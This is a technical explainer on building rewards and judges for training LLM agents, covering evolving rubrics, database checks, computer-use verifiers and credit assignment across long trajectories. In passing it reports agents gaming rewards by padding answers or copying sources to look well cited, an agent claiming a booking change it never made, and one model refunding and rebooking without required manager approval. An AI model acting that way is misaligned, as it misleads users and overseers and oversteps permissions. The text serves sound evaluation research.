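### Changing the criteria during training

All these rubrics stay fixed during training, but an agent can find weaknesses in them that nobody foresaw. For the full version of DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues therefore kept the initial search-based criteria and added new ones throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared several attempts at a question, including the agent's search results. GPT-4.1 then wrote positive criteria for strengths that the rubric didn't cover and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scored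 the final answers 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average from 53.9 to 65.6. The best earlier open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 50.0, and OpenAI's commercial system scored 64.9. In a separate comparison, leaving out the added criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. The initial criteria therefore probably account for most of the improvement.

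To limit the cost, the researchers removed any added criterion on which all attempts at a question scored the same, and from the rest kept the criteria with the most varied scores. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a criterion on which they all score the same has no effect at that point in training. But scores are also identical when every attempt fails. If all the agent's early attempts deleted the 300 records, this rule would discard item 1 when the agent most needed it. The developer should therefore put such an item in the permanent part of the rubric.

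*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduced criteria in stages instead, adding one from a prewritten list every 100 training steps. The newest criterion had half the total weight and the earlier ones shared the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights were 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A frozen copy of the original model compared the attempts in pairs on each criterion, and an attempt's reward was its weighted share of wins.

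The main test was short fiction, with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 judged the variants on another set of prompts, again against the original model:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Staged rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% |
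| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Staged rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

For fiction, most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding criteria in stages helped only when stories were compared this way. The order of the criteria mattered less than the word "curriculum" suggests, since three random orders gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%.

Comparisons added less on health questions. The full method improved on the original model by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for the staged rubric with absolute scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria are easier to verify. They propose using the method for long tasks by adding stages of the task along with the criteria, but have not yet done so.

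Adding criteria to a rubric may not be enough if the scoring rule stays the same. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a response with made-up statistics, which can keep a high score even after the rubric gains a criterion about evidence. A separate penalty would work better. In their system, a model reviews recent attempts every five training steps and can propose changes to the criteria, the scoring or the way scores combine. The system tests each change on the same attempts and keeps it only if it fixes the problem without disrupting rewards that already worked. In tests on writing and role-play, this method scored higher with all three judge models than the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues or DR Tulu's method.

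### Where people come in

The main objection to these methods is that one model now often writes the rubric and another grades the work, so human judgement may enter only through the prompt that tells the first model what a good rubric looks like.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who grades in training | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Models, usually from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | Some reference answers; human-written rubrics in one comparison |
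| Goel and colleagues | Models, from research papers | Copy of the original model | The papers; expert ratings after training |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, after a search | GPT-4.1-mini | User questions; human-written or human-checked test criteria |
| Mei and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini or the agent, after research | A model | Source material; some test criteria |
| Motwani and colleagues | The researchers | Copy of the original model | The criteria; ratings of stories after training |

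The table largely supports the objection, because no person graded the attempts during training. But people did judge some of the results, and experts preferred the trained model's research plans, while annotators preferred the stories. DR Tulu also improved on benchmarks with criteria that people had written or checked. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, to write the rubrics and grade the answers, the average score still rose from 53.9 to 58.3. That gain did not require a stronger model's judgement.

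There is less evidence that model-written criteria match what experts would have written. Experts considered 84% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' study necessary for a good plan, but this figure doesn't account for criteria missing from the list. A rubric with only items 2 to 4 could do well on such a test and still fail to catch the dropped records.

Agreement in grading was also modest. A panel of three strong models agreed with the experts' consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such verdicts can show that one model writes better plans on average, but they are unreliable for a single plan. Mei and colleagues' comparison with the benchmarks' own criteria is also inconclusive, because two of the four sets they describe as expert-authored are the medical and science rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated with models.

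Researchers can turn a small amount of expert judgement into scoring criteria before training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had.

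The trained agent did up to 6% better at getting a correct passage into the top three results than an agent trained on a pass-or-fail reward. We can't credit all of this gain to the experts, because the reward also included an automatic score based on known answers. Still, the order of work is sensible. For the city, a statistician could review a hundred old analyses and explain what was wrong with each, and those explanations would probably mention missing people.

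### Signs of a bad rubric

An agent learns very little from a criterion that nearly every attempt passes. If each of the eight attempts in a group independently has a 95% chance of passing, all eight will pass in about 66% of groups (0.95^8), and the criterion will have no effect on training in those groups. Developers should track pass rates and find out whether the agent has mastered the criterion or the judge is too lenient. Goel and colleagues made their grader stricter by having it list a plan's weaknesses before giving verdicts.

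Rewards can also rise without any improvement in the work. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on fiction with a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. In the research-plan study, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, began to diverge from them after about 120 training steps. The researchers used the version from step 100.

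Both teams used stronger models to detect this. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use. People therefore need to rate samples from different points in training without knowing which version of the model produced them. If their ratings stay flat while the reward rises, the rubric or the judge is flawed.

The risk grows when an agent writes its own rubrics. Mei and colleagues deliberately let a 30-billion-parameter model do this for too long, and its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. There was a warning one round earlier, when the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99 rose from 5.4% to 19.5%. They suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value.

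Padding is easier to see. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and judge models also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Goel and colleagues set the 750-word limit because plans grew much longer in their early experiments. Even with the limit, later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly.

In the city's case, the agent might learn to end every report with "some incomplete records may be missing". A lenient judge would accept this for item 1, although the city would learn nothing from it about the 300 people. The criterion should require the report to state how many people were left out, why, and what share of them found work, and the judge should check all three against the original data.

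## Building a model that judges trajectories

Counting the people in the city's analysis takes no judgement. A program can compare the number of rows in the agent's final table with the 2,000 in the original. This takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time. A program is the best judge when developers can define success through facts like this one, but they need a model to judge whatever they can't reduce to such facts.

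### Checking the end state with a program

Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a test environment for AI agents, around office work that leaves its results in a database, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe how it scores an attempt:

1. The software resets the database to a fixed starting state and gives each attempt its own copy, so that attempts can't affect one another.
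2. The agent talks to a simulated user, who reveals some facts only when asked, and changes records with the tools provided.
3. When the attempt ends, a program extracts the changes the agent made.
4. A set of checks, c(1) to c(m), each returns 1 or 0. They cover the final records, the changes and, in 30 of the 507 test tasks, the agent's last message.

The reward is the product of the checks:

reward = c(1) × c(2) × … × c(m)

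A single failed check makes the reward 0. The agent can reach the correct records by any route, but it gets no reward if it also changes a record without permission.

Microsoft describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the special-requests field in the booking was still empty. A judge reading only the conversation might have approved the agent's work. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a case in which the agent instead did too much. A traveller wanted to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the language model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and marked the request as solved.

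Microsoft's researchers then used the checks as the reward in 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. The results for the whole test set, with 20 attempts per task, were as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
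| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Kundu and Milletari report the middle row. The other figures after training come from *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. Training made the agent more consistent but didn't widen the range of tasks it could solve. The middle row exaggerates the change, because an agent with a 95% chance of passing a task will pass all 20 attempts only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Improving by a few percentage points on tasks the agent already passed on most attempts can therefore add many tasks to the number it passes on all 20.

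The researchers trained on 187 tasks that the original model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward would have had no effect on training. It is unclear how far the improvement carries over to new kinds of work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's announcement described the test as covering different domains from the training tasks, while the notes published with the code described the domains as the same. The training tasks are not public, so outsiders can't check which description is correct.

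### What these checks miss

A program checks only what its developer thought to include. If the city's developer wrote one to check that the report gave one percentage for each group and that both percentages matched the final table, the report with the 300 missing people would pass. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that such checks take a lot of human labour to write and work poorly for tasks that are open-ended or have several valid solutions.

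The checks can also be wrong. *Arctic-SWE*, a paper from the data company Snowflake, audited three public collections of programming tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks had tests that accepted an incorrect fix. Removing these tasks or strengthening their tests improved the trained agents' accuracy on other tasks.

Even a correct check of the end state rewards every step that came before it. Training software often repairs an agent's badly formatted commands and lets the attempt continue, so if the attempt succeeds, those commands are rewarded too. Snowflake's researchers ran 13 malformed commands through four public training frameworks, and most of the commands still ran. The researchers now end an attempt at the first malformed command and give it zero reward.

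Developers should also prevent technical breakdowns from affecting the reward. If a server crashes during an attempt, a score of 0 would penalise the agent for the crash. The ThinkingBox interface, described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, reports such breakdowns separately from failed tasks.

### A model that outputs one number

The cheapest learned judge is a language model with a different last layer. Normally that layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The new one outputs a single number, s, for the whole input, which here consists of the task and the trajectory or a shortened version of it. The logistic function converts s into a probability of success:

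p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Developers train this scalar judge on trajectories that people or programs have labelled as successes or failures. Training reduces a loss of −ln(p) for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure. If s is 2.0, p is 0.88, and the loss is only 0.13 if the attempt succeeded but 2.13 if it failed. A confident mistake therefore leads to a large correction. If the labels are preference comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula replaces this loss. Motif trained its scalar judge of NetHack messages this way.

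The judge processes the input once and generates no text, so it can score very many attempts. But it usually needs many labels and gives no reason for its scores. If the city's evaluators labelled attempts after reading only the reports, a score of 0.88 might reflect sound analysis or a firmly worded headline. To find out which, the developer would have to compare scores for attempts that differ in only one of these respects.

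### A model that writes an assessment first

A generative judge writes an assessment before giving its verdict, which lets it work through several requirements first. A capable general-purpose model can do this from a prompt, without any training on labelled trajectories. Developers can also train the judge on written reviews, which worked well for the graders in Ye and Benton's experiments. Writing an assessment of every attempt takes more compute than producing a single number, but a person can read the reasons for the verdict.

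WebJudge, a judge for agents that use websites, first extracts the key points from the task. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and reaches a verdict from at most five screenshots and the full list of actions. An older judge from the WebVoyager project receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions.

A judge can give readable reasons for a wrong verdict. For example, "The agent cleaned the data, calculated both rates and reported them accurately" is a true description of the city's flawed analysis. The judge might also lack the evidence it needs. Cui and colleagues point out that screenshots can miss proof of success, which may be in a file or setting that never appeared on screen.

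@IT's *AIエージェントに疑問視？* (2026) describes a Microsoft study of agents handling several office tasks at once. Verdicts based on the files the agents produced agreed with people's verdicts about 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for verdicts based on screenshots and action logs. The researchers think the usual method, which relies on screenshots and logs, may underrate what agents achieve.

### Searching the record for evidence

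The third kind of judge decides for itself what evidence to examine. Some of these judges search only the recording, as SeekJudge does when it requests one screenshot at a time. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, present a more systematic search, which they call the Universal Verifier. It runs on a prompted model, GPT-5.2, and proceeds as follows:

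1. The model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the trajectory.
2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, it takes the k most relevant screenshots and notes what each one shows.
4. It scores the rubric from the list of actions, then scores it again with the evidence from the screenshots, which overrides the agent's own claims.
5. It searches the trajectory for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for.
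6. It decides whether the user's goal was met, and locates and classifies any errors.

A trajectory with 100 actions has 101 screenshots, counting the one at the start. With six criteria, step 2 produces 606 relevance ratings. If k is 5, the model then examines at most 30 screenshot-criterion pairs, grouped by criterion. A judge that reads only the last few screenshots uses less compute but misses anything that appeared briefly in the middle. A judge that reads all 101 at once has to find the few that matter.

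Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in their judge to better rubrics. Models often invented requirements that weren't in the task. An example would be requiring a chart in the city's report when the city never asked for one. Criteria also overlapped, so the agent lost points several times for one early error. When a model wrote the rubric and scored the agent's work in the same request, it wrote criteria that fitted what the agent had done, so the Universal Verifier writes the rubric first. Some criteria are conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the judge drops whichever criterion doesn't apply.

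### Good work and good results

The Universal Verifier gives two separate rewards. The process reward shows how well the agent worked:

process reward = points earned / points available

Both totals include only the criteria that apply. The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

Process and outcome rewards differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. An agent may find the right product in an online shop but be unable to buy it because the site requires a login the agent doesn't have. The agent gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure. A single combined score would either penalise the agent for the missing login or reward it although the user got nothing. Hallucinations, choosing the wrong product and giving up after one try are within the agent's control, so they lower the process reward.

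If the file with the comparison group were missing in the city's case, an agent that reported this and stopped could earn a high process reward and an outcome reward of 0. The deletion at step 60 was the agent's own choice, so it should lower both rewards if the judge recognises it as a mistake. The rubric might not mention the deletion, but the judge also searches for unrequested actions, which gives it a second chance to find the mistake. Rosset and colleagues added this search because no rubric can list every way a task might go wrong.

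### Agreement with people

In-house experts labelled 140 web trajectories for process and outcome. The first author then developed the judge over 32 experiments in three weeks, checking each version against labels like these. The judge's agreement with the experts on outcomes rose from almost none to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7.

The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, try to design the judge. It started with the same code and general principles but without the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. Its judge levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 after roughly a day, because the agent made small, cautious edits and missed the large structural changes behind the expert's biggest gains. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it beat the expert's result. All of this work used the 140 trajectories, so part of the agreement may come from fitting the judge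 to them.

A second set of 106 trajectories, labelled by outside annotators, is a fairer test. At least two people labelled each trajectory, and a third broke ties. The table shows agreement on outcomes. The false positive rate is the share of failed trajectories that a judge marks as successes.

| Judge | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
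| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Both the design and the stronger model contribute to the advantage. Rosset and colleagues credit only the design, and the kappa values support them, but switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 accounts for more than half of the drop in the false positive rate from 60% to 8%.

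The Universal Verifier also rejects almost a third of real successes. This is often acceptable in training because it passes few failures. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts are real successes. At the rates in the table, the Universal Verifier would pass about 21 of them and 6 failures, so 79% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would pass 26 successes and 42 failures, which lowers the share to 39%.

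The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about as well as the judge agreed with their combined verdicts. When they saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the judge had found failures the annotators missed. That is plausible, but the experiments on overreliance suggest that some annotators may simply have deferred to it. All the labelled trajectories came from one small web agent, Fara-7B, and the researchers measured the judge's agreement with people, not what an agent learns from these rewards.

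### Inspecting the machine itself

A judge with access to the computer can look for evidence that the agent's record doesn't contain. Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, which uses a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, so that a planned check can't be mistaken for a completed one. If VAGEN needs more evidence, it looks at earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough, it runs commands or Python code, or operates the computer with the same actions as the agent. It then returns a verdict of 0 or 1 and a confidence level.

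Cui and colleagues argue that such a judge is feasible because checking a task is easier than doing it. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 55.9% of the time as the agent and 83.1% as the judge, and needed 28.5 steps to act but only 17.4 to judge. The step counts are good evidence that judging takes less work. The success rates are harder to compare, because random guessing would get half of the verdicts right, while random actions would almost never complete a desktop task.

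A judge that acts on the computer can also spoil the evidence, for example by saving a file that the agent forgot to save. Resetting the machine after each inspection is slow, so when Cui and colleagues run the judge several times on one attempt, they allow it only to read information. This keeps the state the same for every run.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in controlling what counts as evidence. After the agent has finished, the judge inspects the machine, for example its folders and database structures, and only then writes its rubric. This helps the judge find where an unfamiliar program stores its data, but it loses some of the protection that Rosset and colleagues get by writing the rubric blind. Every mandatory requirement must still follow from the user's instruction.

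VeriCUA classes the agent's statement that it has finished as a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't establish success. A database query or a screenshot taken after the action counts as an observation. For each requirement, the software then applies fixed rules:

- The requirement is met if suitable observations support it.
- It is unmet if separate checks contradict it.
- Otherwise, it is unknown.

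An attempt succeeds if it meets every mandatory requirement and fails if it misses any. When working on a live machine, VeriCUA gives no verdict if it finds no unmet requirements but cannot determine whether some were met.

In the hotel booking example, the agent's statement "I've added your quiet-room request" would be only a claim. A query that returned an empty special-requests field would contradict it. A second check, perhaps of the booking's notes, could show whether the agent had stored the request elsewhere.

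Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged screenshots in one pass and with a checking script that a model had written for each task. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the three test environments were a phone, AndroidWorld, and a desktop computer, OSWorld:

| Judge | Phone: accuracy | Phone: false positive rate | Desktop: accuracy | Desktop: false positive rate |
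|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Generated script | 82.4% | 16.9% | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 79.5% | 13.9% |

These figures count a missing verdict as a failure. VeriCUA reached a verdict on 82% of the phone attempts, and 95.1% of those verdicts were right. It reached a verdict on 78% of the desktop attempts, and 88.7% of those were right. Leaving the undecided attempts out of training avoids basing rewards on guesses. But if those attempts come mostly from one kind of task, the agent will get little practice at it, so developers should check which tasks they come from.

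### Where the human labels went

None of these evidence-gathering judges learned from a large set of human labels. The Universal Verifier was designed with the help of in-house labels and tested on outside ones, and the first author's three weeks of work on the prompts probably mattered as much as either set. VAGEN and VeriCUA rely on prompted models, and people contributed mainly through the benchmarks, whose hand-written checks supplied the correct verdicts for VeriCUA's tests on live machines. Sun and colleagues also used human-labelled recordings to test VeriCUA without access to a machine. In ThinkingBox, nobody labels individual attempts because the checks for each task decide the reward.

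The city could combine two of these approaches. A program would count the people in the final table. If any were missing, a judge with access to the original data would identify them and recalculate the percentages with them included. The judge costs more than the program, but it would run only on attempts the program had flagged.

| Task | Suitable judge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a record or file with a known correct state | Program | Harm that nobody wrote a check for |
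| Many similar attempts, with plenty of reliable labels | Scalar judge | High scores for style, with no reasons given |
| The record is short and contains all the evidence | Generative judge | Convincing reasons for a wrong verdict |
| The record is long and the machine is no longer available | Judge that searches the recording | Effects that never appeared on screen |
| The decisive evidence is in files or databases | Judge with access to the machine | High cost, or a judge that alters the evidence |

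## Dividing one judgement among many steps

Suppose a judge with access to the city's data finds that 300 people are missing and correctly fails the attempt. The training algorithm still has to determine which of the attempt's 300 steps to make less likely. If it has only one score for the whole attempt, it discourages loading the data and checking the arithmetic as much as it discourages the deletion at step 60. After a successful attempt, it encourages every step, including mistakes that happened to do no harm.

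This credit assignment problem gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, cites a set-up in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Failed attempts also contain a lot of useful work. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, failed 96.5% of its sampled attempts at several long tasks. Human annotators and a language model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in those failures, though the standard was generous, since a command could count just for running correctly.

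### One number for every token

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the agent's average final reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its average final reward after taking action a there. If the average is 0.6 just before step 60 and 0.1 just after the deletion, the deletion's advantage is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Nobody knows these values for a language-model agent, and training a second large model to estimate them takes a lot of memory and can be unstable.

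Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that second model. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward R(i) with the rest of its group:

A(i) = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The update applies the same advantage to every token the agent wrote in an attempt. Those tokens become more likely in their context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

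With enough attempts the mistakes tend to cancel out, because helpful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. But eight attempts are very few for working out which of 300 steps helped. And if all eight fail, every advantage is 0. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' sample, 85.6% of groups had no successes.

### Moving rewards and adding rewards

Researchers worked on this problem for games and robots long before there were language-model agents. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a model to predict the final reward from the record so far, then rewards each step with the resulting change in the prediction, a method called return redistribution. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at step 60, that step receives −0.5 immediately instead of sharing a penalty with the other steps at step 300. As long as the new rewards for every attempt add up to the old total, each policy's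 average total reward is unchanged, so the best policy stays the same.

Potential-based shaping leaves the original reward in place and adds something to it. The developer chooses a potential, Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising situation s is, and each step from s to s′ earns an extra

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential must depend only on the situation and must have the same value, normally 0, wherever an attempt can end.

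A simple example without discounting (γ = 1) shows why. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the data has loaded, 0.7 once the table is complete and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to 0. The agent is rewarded early for progress, but this doesn't raise its total reward. If the developer forgot the last subtraction, an agent that built a table and then stopped would keep an extra 0.7.

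Both guarantees concern the developer's original reward. If that reward is higher for the report from the run with the deletion, the redistributed or shaped version will be too.

### Letting the judge cite steps

A judge that checks a rubric already knows more than its final score conveys, because each criterion usually depends on a few steps. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, ask the judge to name those steps and use its answers to divide the advantage. For each task, the procedure is as follows:

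1. The agent makes six attempts.
2. The judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria from the task's instructions, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list.
3. It marks every attempt as pass, fail or not applicable on each criterion and cites the steps responsible.
4. The software drops any criterion that no attempt failed. An attempt's reward is (passes − fails) / (passes + fails).
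5. GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages, and a formula divides each attempt's advantage among its steps.

The formula starts with the quality of step j, which is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it:

Q(j) = passes citing j / (passes citing j + fails citing j)

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight of a step, w(j), is Q(j) if the attempt's advantage is zero or positive and 1 − Q(j) if it is negative, so encouragement goes mainly to good steps and discouragement to bad ones. Every token in step j then gets the advantage

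a(j) = A × N × w(j) / (n(j) × W)

where A is the attempt's advantage, n(j) the number of tokens in step j, N the number of tokens in all the steps, and W the sum of the weights.

Take a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 and three steps. N is 200, and the weights add up to 1.5.

| Step | Tokens | Quality | Weight | Advantage per token | Total for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
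| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 1 | −2.67 | −133.3 |

The totals add up to −200, the same as GRPO would have applied by giving −1 to each of the 200 tokens, so the formula redistributes the penalty without changing its overall size. Dividing by n(j) makes a step's total depend on its weight, not its length.

A step's advantage never has the opposite sign to its attempt's. This prevents a mistaken judge from penalising steps in a good attempt, but it also means that a bad step in a relatively good attempt gets 0 instead of a penalty. Even a poor attempt can be relatively good. In one logged example, an attempt that failed three of its five criteria had a positive advantage because the others in its group were worse.

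In a long attempt, most of the penalty can fall on steps the judge doesn't cite. Suppose the judge fails the city's analysis and cites only five of the 300 steps: step 60, which failed its criterion, and four others, which passed theirs. The average quality is 0.8, so each of the 295 uncited steps has a weight of 0.2, for a total of 59. Step 60 has a weight of 1, so it receives about 1.7% of the penalty. That is five times an equal share, but more than 98% still falls on steps that were not at fault. Gandhi and colleagues' agents took about 15 to 25 turns per task, so this dilution would have been much milder for them.

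### Results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A typical task is to accept all pending payment requests from coworkers and friends. They tested it on 168 normal tasks and 417 harder ones with unfamiliar apps, and checked success with the benchmark's own programs.

| Training | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
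| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Outcome reward from the benchmark's tests | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Changing rubric | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Changing rubric with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% |
| DRACO with the agent's own model as judge | 81.1% | 61.0% |

The full DRACO method beats the outcome reward by 5.3 points on normal tasks, although it never uses the benchmark's tests in training. On the harder tasks, its lead shrinks to 1.6 points, and it is only 1.0 point ahead of the plain fixed rubric. If success means completing a harder task in all three test runs, the fixed rubric is ahead, at 45.6% against 43.9%. Each setting seems to have had a single training run, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence of a real difference. A control model trained on random rewards still reached 74.0% on normal tasks.

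Step credit did little for the fixed rubric because there was usually nothing to divide. If an attempt passes every criterion, all its steps have the same quality. By the last quarter of training, step credit had no effect in 91.9% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 56.5% with the changing rubric, either because the attempt passed every criterion or because no criteria remained.

The method uses no human labels. GPT-5.4 writes the criteria, applies them and assigns the blame, and people provide only its instructions and the choice of tasks. There is also little evidence about each step, since the median step is cited by one criterion. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better results don't show that credit reached the right steps, because a policy can improve despite wrong credit or fail to improve with correct credit.

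### Estimating a step's value from what follows

The most direct way to value a step is to let the agent carry on from it several times and count the successes. If six of ten continuations succeed from step 59 but only one of ten from step 60, the deletion cut the expected reward from about 0.6 to about 0.1. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Choudhury's AgentPRM (2025) used this method. (Xi and colleagues use the same name for another model that scores agents' steps.) A model can then learn to predict values estimated this way, much as the small scorer in PRInTS did for web searches.

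The estimate is easy to understand but takes a lot of computation. Labelling one attempt by running ten continuations from each of the city's 300 steps, with an average of 150 steps left, takes 450,000 further steps. Yao and colleagues call this impractical for long tasks. The estimate also requires a reliable way to tell which continuations succeeded.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the extra attempts. Their method, HCAPO, shows the agent's own model how a successful attempt ended and measures how likely the model now finds each action. Dividing by the average for the attempt gives a ratio:

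ρ = likelihood of this action, given the ending / average likelihood of the attempt's actions, given the ending

If an action has a likelihood of 0.6 and the average likelihood in its attempt is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, so the action gets 1.5 times the credit of an average one. The algorithm multiplies the ratio by the final reward, normalises the result within the group and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

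This method needs no judge, and its only labels are the benchmark's verdicts on outcomes. But when a failed attempt gets a reward of 0, the product of reward and ratio is 0 for every action, so the method can't identify the action that caused the failure. The ratio may also reward actions that merely look normal. For example, a model told that the city's analysis ended in a tidy table and a firm conclusion would probably rate it very likely that the agent had dropped incomplete records along the way.

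Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, also give a copy of the agent's model, which they call the teacher, information that the agent lacked when it acted, such as the error message that followed a command. If the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the agent did, the update gives that token more credit in a good attempt (positive advantage) and less blame in a bad one (negative advantage). For example, if the agent gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.3, its weight is 1.5 in a good attempt and 1/1.5, or 0.67, in a bad one. The software then limits how far the weight can move from 1.

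The reward alone determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the teacher mostly adjusts the size of that change. In a smaller part of the training, the agent imitates the teacher's choice of actions directly. Li and colleagues reduce the teacher's influence as training goes on, because the agent could otherwise learn to imitate a teacher whose information it will never have. They compared several kinds of feedback and found that immediate feedback tied to the action worked better than longer or more revealing material.

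A teacher could also read a written diagnosis of what went wrong. According to Gandhi and colleagues, a related method from May 2026, HINT-SD by Yeo and colleagues, has a language model review an attempt and locate the step that failed. The training signal then depends on whether that model picks the right step. If the diagnosis blamed the failure on overclaiming in the city's report, the agent would learn to write more cautiously, but the training would not address the deletion.

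### Rewarding progress before the end

The alternative is to reward steps as they happen. In TRCA, a language model writes criteria for each type of task before training starts. The criteria cover actions that reveal useful information, complete something the task requires, or are invalid. During training, software checks the environment's response to see whether a step meets a criterion, so no judge model runs.

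Adding up these rewards would let an agent be rewarded repeatedly for meeting the same criterion, and Motif also needed a safeguard against this. Zhang and colleagues therefore base most of the reward on criteria the agent meets for the first time in an attempt. If finding a mug is worth 0.1 and the agent finds it five times by reopening the same cupboard, this part of the reward totals 0.1, not 0.5. Removing this part hurt results more than removing the simple sum, but combining the two worked better than using this part alone (92.0% against 88.3% success on household tasks).

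The first-time reward is the change in a running total of criteria met, so it resembles shaping. But the total isn't reset at the end, and attempts can finish with different totals, so shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply. An agent could in principle earn more reward by meeting criteria than by finishing the task.

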